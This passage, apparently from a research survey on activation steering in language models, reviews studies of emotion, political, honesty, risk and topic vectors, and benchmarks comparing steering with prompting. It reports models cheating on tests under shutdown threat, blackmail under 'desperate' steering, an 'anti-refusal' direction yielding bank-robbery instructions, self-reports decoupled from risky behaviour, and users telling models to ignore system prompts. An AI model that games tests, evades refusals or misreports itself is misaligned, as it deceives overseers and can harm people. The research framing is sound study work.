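Valence had less consistent effects. Lowering it reduced agreement on the political questions from 78% to 47%. On questions about language research, agreement started at 97%, and both raising and lowering valence reduced it. The most likely explanation is that any disturbance would have reduced agreement on these questions, since opposite interventions had the same effect and the rate had so little room to rise.

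*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a third dimension, dominance, which is how much in control someone feels. Its method, E-STEER, uses a sparse autoencoder at one layer of Qwen3-8B. It finds the features that differ most between prompts that assign opposite emotional states, keeps those that differ consistently, and steers along the directions these features add to the activations. Each dimension runs from −10 to 10.

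Moderate settings generally worked best. Success on logic, programming and mathematics problems was highest at an arousal of +3, a 4.7% improvement over neutral, and fell towards both extremes. The creativity of short stories, as judged by a language model, peaked at a valence of +3. When the model acted as an agent, planning and carrying out several steps, its overall success improved by 16.0% at a valence of −3, 16.7% at an arousal of +3 and 28.0% at a dominance of +3.

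The researchers compare these inverted-U curves with the psychological finding that people perform best at moderate arousal. But strong steering in any direction damages a model, which would also produce an inverted U. To partly address this, they replaced the emotion features with random ones. Performance then varied 70.9% less, so the features do matter. The reported gains are probably still too high, because the best of several noisy scores will usually beat the neutral score somewhat by chance.

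Sun, Li and colleagues also acknowledge that valence, arousal and dominance are not strictly independent. A gain from raising dominance could therefore come partly from a change in valence.

### Political answers

Emotion steering can also change a model's answers to questions unrelated to its own situation. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues gave three models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's views on concrete policies with those of the parties. In Mistral-7B, positive emotions pushed individual answers to the left and negative emotions to the right.

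Some individual answers changed, but the ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. This is possible because a few answers can change without altering which party is the closest match overall. The ranking alone would have shown no effect, and the individual answers alone might have suggested that the model now favored a different party.

The other two models' answers hardly varied, so the researchers learned little from them. Qwen-2.5-7B's answers were fixed on 89% of the questions and Gemma-2-9B's on 95%. For comparison, Hollbeck and colleagues also made a vector for two styles of moral reasoning, one based on duties and one on consequences. In Mistral, this vector changed answers to moral dilemmas but not to the political questions. So not every working steering vector produces the political effect, though the effect was seen in only one model.

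### Why the results differ

The results from Claude and Qwen suggest that calm reduces cheating, but one informal experiment found the opposite. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post by an independent researcher, describes a test on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. In the test scenario, the model has failed a coding task seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again, but it can fake a pass by changing a setting. Adding "calm" and "confident" vectors together raised cheating from 26% to 44%, and subtracting them lowered it to 4%.

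This is weak evidence. LessWrong, the forum where the author submitted the post, automatically rejected it under its rule against text written or edited by language models. Each condition had only 50 responses, and the two language models that judged whether a response was cheating agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The author considers differences below about 15 percentage points unreliable, and the rise from 26% to 44% is just above that threshold.

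The effect also depended on how the model could cheat. In a second version, where the model could copy a stored answer, the same calm and confident steering reduced cheating from 46% to 8%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. Because both directions lowered the rate, this looks like another case where any disturbance would have done so. In a third version, where the model could send a false success message, calm and confident steering reduced cheating from 56% to 43%.

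The two vectors also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.88. Adding two unit vectors with that cosine gives a vector √(2 + 2 × 0.88) ≈ 1.94 units long. Unless the author rescaled the sum, adding "calm plus confident" mostly meant steering in one direction at about twice the strength. "Calm" alone left cheating at 22%, close to the unsteered 26%, so the rise with the combined vector may have come from the added strength rather than from confidence.

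Even careful studies can disagree because they may use the same name for different vectors. Anthropic's "calm" vector is the difference between calm and the average emotion, whereas the one in the Gemma-2-2B test is the difference between calm and desperate stories. Anthropic did not release its code, so van der Ben and colleagues reconstructed the method from the paper, and they warn that small differences could affect the numbers. They ran no steering experiments, but they found that the direction for valence can change from one layer to the next. A vector that works at the layer it came from may therefore have a different effect at another.

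The same strength setting can also mean very different amounts of steering. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered at one layer, whereas Jeong, and Sun and colleagues, steered at all of them. The two Qwen3 models in the valence-arousal study needed about seven times the strength that Llama did for comparable changes in behaviour. This could mean that Qwen is harder to steer, or just that its activation vectors are longer.

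Measuring how far the activations move doesn't solve this. In Jeong's experiments, steering towards happiness raised the dot product with the happiness vector by 16 in one Llama model and by 7,591 in a Gemma model. But the Gemma family's activations nearly all point the same way. In the version Jeong checked, even the activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.988. Gemma's larger figure probably reflects this geometry rather than a stronger emotion.

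The measured effect of an intervention also depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour. A model that cheats 97% of the time can hardly cheat more, and a questionnaire can't detect a political shift in a model that gives fixed answers. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why adding task badness had no effect on GPT-OSS. Its task badness was already high in failing runs, whether or not it cheated.

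### What a fair comparison needs

A steering experiment should include random vectors of the same length as the emotion vector, added at the same layers and tokens, to test whether the disturbance alone could explain a change in behaviour. One random vector isn't enough, because its effect could be unusually large or small. Sun and colleagues' study has a better baseline of nine random directions.

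A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents, so it may disrupt the model less than a meaningful direction would. An unrelated emotion is therefore a useful second control. If Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had used only the random vector, the full 33-point reduction from subtracting desperation would have seemed specific to desperation.

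Researchers also need to test several strengths in both directions and check that the output is still coherent. In the valence-arousal study, under 2% of Llama's responses to the refusal tests were abnormal at strengths up to 0.20. At 0.45, 29–71% were abnormal for arousal and 84–94% for negative valence, so a behaviour rate measured at that strength would partly reflect how a classifier labels abnormal responses.

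Measures of fluency can miss this kind of damage. Jeong used perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. In one Llama model, perplexity rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8 between the weakest and strongest steering, as the text became incoherent. In two Gemma models, the text became repetitive and therefore easier to predict, so perplexity fell as if the text had improved.

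### Functional emotions and felt experience

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions". By this they mean that its internal representations of emotion concepts help produce patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. This definition doesn't require the model to feel anything, and the researchers say their findings don't imply subjective experience.

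The steering experiments support the functional claim to a fair degree, because changing the "desperate" vector changes what Claude does, often in the way one would expect of a desperate person. They can't support the further claim that Claude feels desperate, because steering a model's behavior isn't enough to show feeling. Fixing one unit in Radford and colleagues' network for Amazon reviews made it write negative reviews, but this gives us no reason to think the network felt disappointed.

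The vectors aren't specific to Claude's own situation either. The "desperate" vector also becomes active when the model reads another person's pleas, and when Claude writes a story, the vectors reflect the character's emotions. Adding the "desperate" vector may therefore strengthen the idea of a desperate character in the text the model is producing. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head. This comparison doesn't settle whether the model feels the emotion, because actors differ in how much they feel of what they portray.

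Asking a steered model how it feels doesn't show whether it has emotions, because a vector that makes sad words more likely will also make "I feel sad" more likely, whether or not the model feels any sadness. The preference experiment has the same problem, since Claude's choice of a letter was itself the behaviour that steering changed. Zou and colleagues wrote that their results demonstrate that the model can track its own emotional responses, but a change in the tone of its replies is not enough to establish this. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more carefully that they are not trying to prove that the model has or experiences emotions.

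None of this shows that models feel nothing. To tell from behaviour and activations alone whether a model feels anything, researchers would need a theory of which physical or computational states involve feeling, and there is no agreed theory. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that represents the Assistant's emotional state. This is a difference from people, but without an agreed theory, researchers can't say whether feeling requires such activity.

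Critics on social media accused Anthropic of anthropomorphising its model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. Anthropic answers that "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern with demonstrable effects on behaviour, and that people who refuse to use such words may fail to understand what a model is doing. This is a reasonable defence of the word as a label, which also suggested useful experiments on blackmail and cheating, since a desperate person might well resort to either.

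But a direction's label can also mislead. Researchers needed experiments to discover that a broader mixture of shame, frustration and being overwhelmed had a larger effect on Qwen's cheating than desperation alone, and that subtracting too much distress made the model misread its test results. They could not have predicted either effect from the word "desperate".

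## Intervention experiments on topics, honesty and character traits

Steering is easier to test for topics than for honesty or character traits. A text about weddings usually contains words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and Turner and colleagues relied on this in 2023 when they tested activation addition on GPT-2-XL. But a model can sound honest or daring without acting that way.

### Topics

Turner and colleagues first tested whether adding their "weddings" minus blank vector made the model assign higher probability to text about weddings. They took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine wedding words, split them into sentences, and measured the model's perplexity on the sentences with and without the vector. Adding it at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1 lowered perplexity by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences and by 0.6% on the rest.

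Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence worked almost as well as the vector on wedding-related sentences, lowering perplexity by 11%, but it raised perplexity by 13.2% on the others. So the vector does something different from inserting a word. The comparison is a little unfair to prompting, though, because a stray word at the start of a sentence is odd text, and a more natural prompt might have raised perplexity less.

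For other topics, the researchers generated 100 texts without steering and 100 with each topic's vector, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each text was about the topic. At a coefficient of 2, the vectors raised relevance by 5–20% for every topic except art. These gains aren't directly comparable to the wedding vector's success rate of over 90%, which counts any text with a wedding-related word, whereas GPT-3.5 judged what the whole text was about. With only 100 texts per condition, the smallest gains could be due to chance.

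Steering towards weddings hardly affected the model's general knowledge. On nearly 30,000 sentences to be completed with a fact, the right word was among the model's top guesses about as often with the steering vector as without it.

Steering reduced the quality of the text more when the vector opposed the prompt. Turner and colleagues gave LLaMA-3 negative film reviews to continue and added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. The share of positive continuations rose from 42% to 67%, but a measure of disfluency rose from 6.1 to 15.2, and the continuations were less relevant to the reviews.

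Some vectors failed. When "Love" was added without subtracting "Hate", the model still insulted the reader. Another vector came from a sentence stating a rule that the word "goose" should be followed by a scream. The model did not follow the rule and wrote garbled text about dying.

Other vectors worked, but not quite as their wording suggests. One contrasted "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" with "I talk about people getting hurt". When the prompt described a rock hurtling towards a child, the unsteered model wrote that it hit him in the head. The steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about", then went on about a family secret and the pain of revealing it. The vector seems to have made the model write about keeping silent.

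Similarly, a vector that contrasted "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" with "The Eiffel Tower is in France" made the model direct the tower's visitors to the Vatican, then describe Rome's architecture and the dome of St Peter's. The vector may have changed where the model placed the tower, or it may just represent Rome. Turner and colleagues chose each example as the most striking of three attempts, so the examples show possible rather than typical effects of steering.

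### Honesty and correct answers

Soon afterwards, Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 chat models more honest and measured the effect on TruthfulQA. They used the multiple-choice version, which counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
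| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

Zou and colleagues used their own variant of activation addition, which relies only on the last token of each prompt. They used a set of general instructions to extract the reading vectors and train LoRRA, so none of the methods was fitted to the test questions.

They interpret these gains as gains in honesty. Reading a truthfulness direction in the 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 54.2% of the time, far more often than the model's own choices did. From this they conclude that the model often knows the right answer but gives a different one, which would be dishonest, and that steering makes it give the answer it believes.

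TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements. Zou and colleagues distinguish this from honesty, which means saying what one believes. Suppose one model knows the answers to 54 questions out of 100 and always says what it believes, while another knows 80 answers but deliberately gets 20 of those wrong. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the first model scores at most 54 and the second scores 60, even though only the first is honest.

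Steering doesn't teach the model any facts, so the higher scores probably don't come from new knowledge. Steering might instead change the kind of answer the model tends to give. On questions that invite misconceptions, a vector that made the model avoid familiar claims would raise the score regardless of what the model represented as true. But accuracy also improved on ordinary question sets as LoRRA's training went on, which counts against this explanation because avoiding familiar claims shouldn't help there.

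It's also unclear whether the unsteered model was being dishonest. A language model learns to predict text, and a common misconception is a probable way for a sentence to continue, so the model could rank it first without believing something else. The direction that picked out the right answers may also reflect how right answers tend to be worded rather than what the model believes.

A plain instruction to be truthful hadn't helped, but when the researchers asked the 13-billion-parameter model to rate the truthfulness of each option using one of seven phrases, its ratings identified the right answer 50.3% of the time. A better question alone could therefore achieve much of what the contrast vector did.

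The honesty vector also affected what models wrote. When asked for a fact about the world, one model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. When the vector was subtracted, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. Zou and colleagues describe this as making the model lie, but a vector for false statements would have the same effect as one for dishonesty.

### Power-seeking and immorality in text games

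Games offer a way to look at a model's choices over a longer stretch. Zou and colleagues used LoRRA to train Llama 2 chat models towards or away from immorality and power-seeking, then had them play 30 text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The benchmark scores how much reward the player earns, as well as how much power it seeks and how immorally it acts:

| Model | Training | Reward | Power | Immorality |
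|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Towards | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B | Away | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B | Towards | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B | Away | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Training away from the two traits with LoRRA lowered the power and immorality scores in the games by about 4–7%, with little effect on reward, even though the training examples did not resemble the games.

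Training towards the traits was less successful. In the larger model, power rose by 0.1 and immorality by 1.0, which could easily be noise over 30 games. If the adapters simply raised or lowered immorality, the effect would probably be clearer in both directions. The smaller model did become more immoral, but it also earned less reward, so it may just have been playing worse.

### Hundreds of concepts at once

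Most early studies covered a handful of concepts. A paper published in *Science* in February 2026 covered 512, using recursive feature machines to find the directions. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, they fell into five classes:

- fears, such as of marriage, insects or buttons;
- experts, such as a medievalist or a social influencer;
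- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused;
- preferences for places, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur;
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace or Neil deGrasse Tyson.

The researchers found a direction for "conspiracy theorist" by training the algorithm on a model's activations for 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. When they strengthened this direction in a model that handles both text and images and asked about the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth from Apollo 17, the model explained the picture's origins as a conspiracy theorist would. Strengthening an "anti-refusal" direction led a model to give instructions for robbing a bank, a request it would normally refuse.

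Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. The bank robbery example supports this claim, because the model refuses when it is only prompted. The conspiracy theorist example is less convincing, because anyone can ask a chatbot to write like a conspiracy theorist.

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint by the same team, describes the method in more detail. The team needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They added each concept's vectors at every layer, and steered models towards particular programming languages, Shakespearean English and invented facts. They report that older contrastive methods could not steer models towards some of these concepts.

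Beaglehole and colleagues also steered towards several concepts at once by adding a weighted sum of the vectors at every layer. Van der Weij and colleagues tried something similar with five behaviours, mostly without success. The results are hard to compare because van der Weij and colleagues counted answers to two-option questions, whereas Beaglehole and colleagues show examples of open-ended text. In one example, a model steered towards both harmfulness and Shakespearean English produced American social security numbers in verse-like prose. Online services accepted the numbers as valid, but a number can pass such a check without belonging to anyone in the training data.

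In the *Science* paper, directions also transferred from one language to another. A direction that only tracked English vocabulary shouldn't transfer, so the result suggests that at least some directions represent something more abstract.

UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* reports that larger and newer models were often easier to steer. Larger models may represent concepts more cleanly, or they may write better, so that the same steering produces a more recognisable persona, such as a medievalist. The researchers did not test closed models such as Claude.

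The paper concludes that models "know more than they express in responses", as quoted by UC San Diego. This fairly describes a model that can explain how to rob a bank but won't. A direction for "fear of marriage" lets a model write as a frightened person would, which any good model of human text must be able to do. It does not show that the model is secretly afraid of marriage.

### What a model says and what it does

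A model can describe its character one way and act another, and researchers can test for this mismatch. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered models towards and away from risk and measured the effects on their self-descriptions and decisions separately.

The study tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. For self-report, the models filled in two questionnaires, a general personality test and one directly about willingness to do risky things. For behaviour, they did two tasks that psychologists use to measure risk-taking in people. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Going further can earn more but also risks a loss.

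The researchers compared nine ways of making a steering vector. Most of them computed a difference of means in the same way, and differed only in what they contrasted:

- Instructions for the task, such as "Take maximum risks", against their opposites.
- The model's own choices. There is no description of risk here, only task situations in which the model took more or less of it.
- Descriptions of a person's traits, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure". Some of these listed only general personality traits, such as being outgoing, and never mentioned risk.

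Two of the nine vectors follow well-known methods. One own-choice vector is based on contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues developed on Llama 2 in 2023. One trait vector is based on Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor and control character traits. In the persona vector method, the model itself generates the material from a short description, here "risk-seeking and bold", and the researchers average the activations over its responses.

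Kocielnik and colleagues added and subtracted each vector, and measured the difference in the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. They expressed this difference in units of how much it varied across random directions. An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 units from the random average. The table gives the number of tests that met this standard, with the median effect in brackets:

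| Vector made from | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 (6.2) | 24 of 32 (6.9 on the general questionnaire, 33.4 on the risk questionnaire) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 (42.1) | weak and inconsistent (1.8) |
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 (0.4–0.7) | 31 of 40 (6.6–8.9) |

Vectors made from descriptions of a daring person, including those made with the persona-vector recipe, reliably made the models describe themselves as daring but never had a clear effect on their decisions. Vectors made from the models' decisions reliably changed those decisions but had no clear effect on how the models described themselves.

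The trait vectors' average effect on behaviour never exceeded 1.3 units when Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the tests at strengths from half to eight times the original. They varied the strength because decisions might be harder to shift than answers to a questionnaire, and so might need stronger vectors.

The vectors that changed behaviour were also nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. To check whether the small overlap mattered, the researchers removed it by projecting all the self-report directions out of the behaviour vectors, and vice versa. The vectors kept 92–102% of their effect.

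The two kinds of output may still share some mechanisms. When the researchers removed directions from the model's activations at every layer, instead of from the vector before adding it, the effects fell much further, to 32–61% of their original size. Later layers may combine information that was separate at the layer where the vector was added. But removing directions at every layer can also damage the model's ability to produce a numerical answer at all, so this result is harder to interpret.

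### Making self-report and behaviour disagree

If one vector changes what the model says and another changes what it does, combining them should set the two independently. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a behaviour vector B and a self-report vector S, both of length 1, as follows:

v = normalise[(1 − β)B + sβS]

Here β is the share of the self-report vector, between 0.3 and 0.7, and s is +1 or −1. With s = +1, adding the mixture should make the model both claim to take more risk and actually take more, and subtracting it should reduce both. With s = −1, the claims and the decisions should move in opposite directions.

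With s = +1, self-report and behaviour moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. Switching s to −1 raised the rate of opposite movements from 8.5% to 77%. This higher rate varied from 69% to 89% between models, and was lowest where the behaviour vector also had some effect on self-report, which worked against the reversal. Giving the self-report vector a larger share made opposite movements more common but weakened the effect on behaviour.

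These percentages count only the direction of each change, so a result counts as a success even if the model's self-descriptions become much more cautious and it turns over only very slightly more cards. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to audit a model by asking it about itself, because someone with access to the activations can make its self-descriptions more cautious while it takes more risk.

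### Reading a vector's label literally

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the inputs that produced it. Given their effects, most of the trait vectors would be more accurately named "describing oneself as a risk-taker" than "risk-taking", the obvious name.

The own-choice vectors did change decisions, but they don't seem to represent a general appetite for risk. If they did, a vector that made the model turn over more cards should also have made it pump the balloon further, but a vector from one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other. The researchers made these vectors by comparing situations in which the model chose to go further with ones in which it stopped earlier, and a sensible player goes further when the odds are good. So the vector may make the model treat the cards as favourable without changing how much risk it is willing to take.

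Vectors from task instructions were the only ones that affected both self-report and behaviour, so they seemed most likely to capture a real disposition. But one instruction was to "flip as many cards as possible", and a vector from such an instruction could simply steer the model towards large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues made twelve directions for shortcuts of this kind, covering quantities, task wording and answer format, and projected them out. The own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on behaviour, while the instruction vectors kept only 32%, which was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random directions.

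In these tasks, taking a risk partly means choosing a large number, so removing that direction may remove some of the concept of risk-taking along with the shortcut. A task in which the risky option is the smaller number would separate the two better.

The vectors' labels can also be misleading in self-report experiments. Vectors made from general personality traits changed answers on both questionnaires as reliably as risk-trait vectors did. Removing the directions of all the other self-report vectors at once reduced the risk-trait vectors' effect to 7% of its original size. Much of what the risk-trait vectors represented was therefore not specific to risk, and may have been closer to a bold, sociable personality.

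Vectors made from descriptions can still change behaviour. Anthropic's "desperate" vector came from stories about desperate characters, and adding it made Claude more likely to blackmail and cheat. In those experiments, the model had a long situation to reason about, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues measured single decisions and studied only one trait. A description of desperation may also imply particular actions, such as taking a shortcut, more directly than "open-minded" implies turning over another card.

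Training may also tie a model's self-descriptions to its behaviour more closely than steering can. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, so their self-descriptions were at least partly informative. To know whether this holds for any particular model, researchers have to measure its behaviour as well as ask it.

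## Benchmark, human-rater and reliability tests

Most of the experiments so far compared a steered model with an unsteered one. This can show that a vector has an effect, but not whether a plain instruction would have worked better or how often steering fails on individual inputs.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that puts prompting, fine-tuning and steering through the same test. They took the concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. There are 500 concepts for each of four layers, two layers per model. Methods that need training get 72 responses that contain the concept and 72 that don't. The steering test then goes as follows:

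1. The model answers ten ordinary instructions at a range of steering strengths.
2. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f).
3. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).
4. The researchers choose the best strength on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

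The harmonic mean is zero if any of the scores being averaged is zero. A helpful, fluent answer that never mentions apple trees scores 0, and so does a fluent answer about apple trees that ignores the question. An ordinary average would give both 1.33. An answer scoring 1, 2 and 2 gets a harmonic mean of 1.5.

The table averages the results over the two layers in each model:

| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
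|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

LoReFT trains small modules that edit the activations of the prompt's tokens, and ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for each concept. The difference of means, the method behind most of the emotion vectors, scored about a third as high as prompting on the smaller model and less than a quarter as high on the larger one. Yet it was among the best methods in AxBench's other test, which measures how well a direction detects the concept in a text. This is further evidence that a direction can detect a concept well but steer the model poorly.

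Two features of the benchmark favour prompting. First, the task is to work a named topic into an answer, which is easy to describe in a prompt, and a model that follows instructions well can do it when asked. Second, the training data are poorly suited to the difference of means. The responses with the concept and those without it answer different instructions, so they aren't contrast pairs, and the vector probably also reflects some of the differences between the instructions.

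### Trained vectors narrow the gap

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, then looked for a better way to train a vector. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses gradient descent, as BiPO does, to make a response with the concept more likely than one without it. BiPO also keeps the steered model close to the original, which the researchers suspect is a mistake when the aim is a response the original would hardly ever write, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS drops that restriction and gives the steered response more weight the less likely the original model is to write it.

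They compared RePS with BiPO and with ordinary training, which simply makes the steered response more likely:

| Method | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Steering vector, ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Steering vector, BiPO | 0.19 | 0.20 | – | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
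| LoReFT fine-tuning, RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

(The two larger models are from the Gemma-3 family. They had a smaller set of 100 concepts and wrote much longer answers, so it's only fair to compare methods within a column.)

The RePS vector narrowed the gap with prompting. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it reached 71% of the prompting score, compared with 22% for the difference of means, and on the largest model it reached 82%. At one layer of the smallest model, it beat prompting by 0.756 to 0.698. But most of the improvement over the difference of means comes from training on outputs rather than from the new objective, which added only 0.01 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.04 on the largest.

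The fine-tuning results are surprising, since a LoRA adapter or a LoReFT module can make more complicated changes than one vector can. Wu and colleagues ran up to 168 trials to find good settings for each combination of method and objective, and they think a longer search might still help fine-tuning. So the table is better evidence that steering vectors are easier to train than fine-tuning methods are, and weak evidence that they work better for large models.

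Prompting was also better at keeping a concept out of an answer. Wu and colleagues rewrote instructions to elicit a concept, then tried to suppress it either with a system prompt or by steering with a negative strength. The largest model scored 1.26 with the prompt and 1.03 with the RePS vector.

Steering did better than prompting when the user attacked the restriction, reversing the earlier order. In this test, the model had to obey 20 rules while the user told it to ignore its system prompt. The largest model scored 0.28 with the system prompt before the user's message, 0.14 with it after, and 0.73 with the steering vector. A message that contradicts the system prompt can't remove a vector added to the activations. The attack also worked better on larger models, presumably because they follow the attacker's instructions better too. Resistance to this attack seems to me the clearest practical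 advantage of steering over prompting in these results, though it only helps a developer who controls how the model runs.

### What control costs in text quality

A benchmark that combines control and quality into one score doesn't show how much quality is lost for each gain in control. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured the two separately in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, published in the Findings of EACL 2026. They steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

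They made difference-of-means vectors from 100 contrast pairs each, for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. They didn't rescale the vectors, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the full average gap between the two kinds of training text. The results for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering at 1 | Steering at 2 |
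|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

For reading difficulty, the goal was a lower score. Steering at a strength of 1 did about as well as prompting. At a strength of 2, it changed topic and sentiment far more than prompting did, but it made the text harder to read than at 1.

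Summary quality held up at low strengths and then fell. For sentiment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to human-written reference summaries was stable at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Beyond about 2 in either direction, every model got substantially worse. The models first invented facts that fitted the vector. With a positive-sentiment vector, for example, they added happy events that weren't in the article. At greater strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector.

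The invented facts are the more worrying of the two failures because the text still reads well, so neither fluency scores nor a reader who hasn't seen the article would detect them. Sentiment vectors caused more of them than readability vectors, which makes sense because a model can simplify a sentence without changing what happened.

Safety training made the models harder to steer toward toxicity. The toxicity vector had almost no effect below a strength of 2, and at that strength the summaries were often just loops of toxic words. In Llama 3B, combining the vector with a prompt that asked for toxic text strongly increased toxicity at moderate strengths, so resistance to the vector alone is a weak safeguard.

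Combining steering with a prompt also helped with harmless properties such as sentiment. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a steering strength of 0.5 plus a suitable prompt shifted sentiment as far as a strength of about 1.5 without one. Braun and colleagues recommend combining the two. The benefit comes from needing less steering, since at the same strength the combination damages the text more than steering alone.

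They also tried skipping tokens whose activations were already further along the direction than the average positive example. Like Lu and colleagues' activation capping, this method intervenes only when it seems necessary. It reduced the damage but also weakened the steering effect.

The researchers write in their abstract that prompting gives weaker control. Their results support this for small models, but they report that the two methods were on par in larger ones and that prompting hardly affected quality. This is a reason to use prompting when the model is large and the property is easy to describe.

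### Human ratings

All of these scores come from automatic measures, and human readers may judge steered text differently. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) is, according to its authors, the first human evaluation of how activation steering changes emotional tone. In the study, 190 people recruited online gave over 7,000 ratings of the texts' emotional intensity and overall quality. With LLaMA-3, steering had a statistically significant effect across the emotions and strengths tested, and it was more consistent than with the older Alpaca model.

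The human quality ratings agreed well with automatic ones on average, with a mean correlation of 0.776, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in the human ratings that the automatic score explained, which was 2% in the worst case and 97% in the best. These correlations concern text quality, so they don't show that a classifier and a person agree about how angry a text is.

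*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) describes a similar test on three models, with eight emotions and 80 scenarios for each. Stronger steering consistently produced more noticeable emotion. The researchers also compared each steered response with the unsteered one to check that the meaning was preserved, and had people rate a sample. This check is especially important for emotions because steering the tone in the summarization study also introduced invented events.

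### When steering goes the wrong way

A steering vector can improve the average result yet have no effect, or a harmful one, on some inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using a measure called steerability. For a question with two possible answers, the model's score for the answer that doesn't show the behaviour is subtracted from its score for the one that does. Steerability is the slope of the best-fit line when this difference is plotted against the steering multiplier.

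Suppose the multiplier takes the values −1, 0 and 1. On one question the difference in scores rises from −1 to 0.5 to 2, a slope of 1.5. On another it falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0, a slope of −0.5, so steering towards the behaviour makes it less likely. The average slope is 0.5, and someone who saw only the average would conclude that the vector works.

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that results depended heavily on the dataset and the behaviour, and that some behaviours could not be steered at all. Vectors also worked less well on prompts that differed from the ones used to make them. Later researchers have mostly tried to explain these findings rather than dispute them.

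Researchers may also develop a method on a few models and never learn how well it works on others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined three methods: DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which capture a task such as translation from examples in the prompt. Later studies cite it as evidence that success varies between models and methods. None of the three methods adds a direction for an emotion or a trait, so the paper is only indirect evidence about the vectors in the previous sections.

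### Directional agreement

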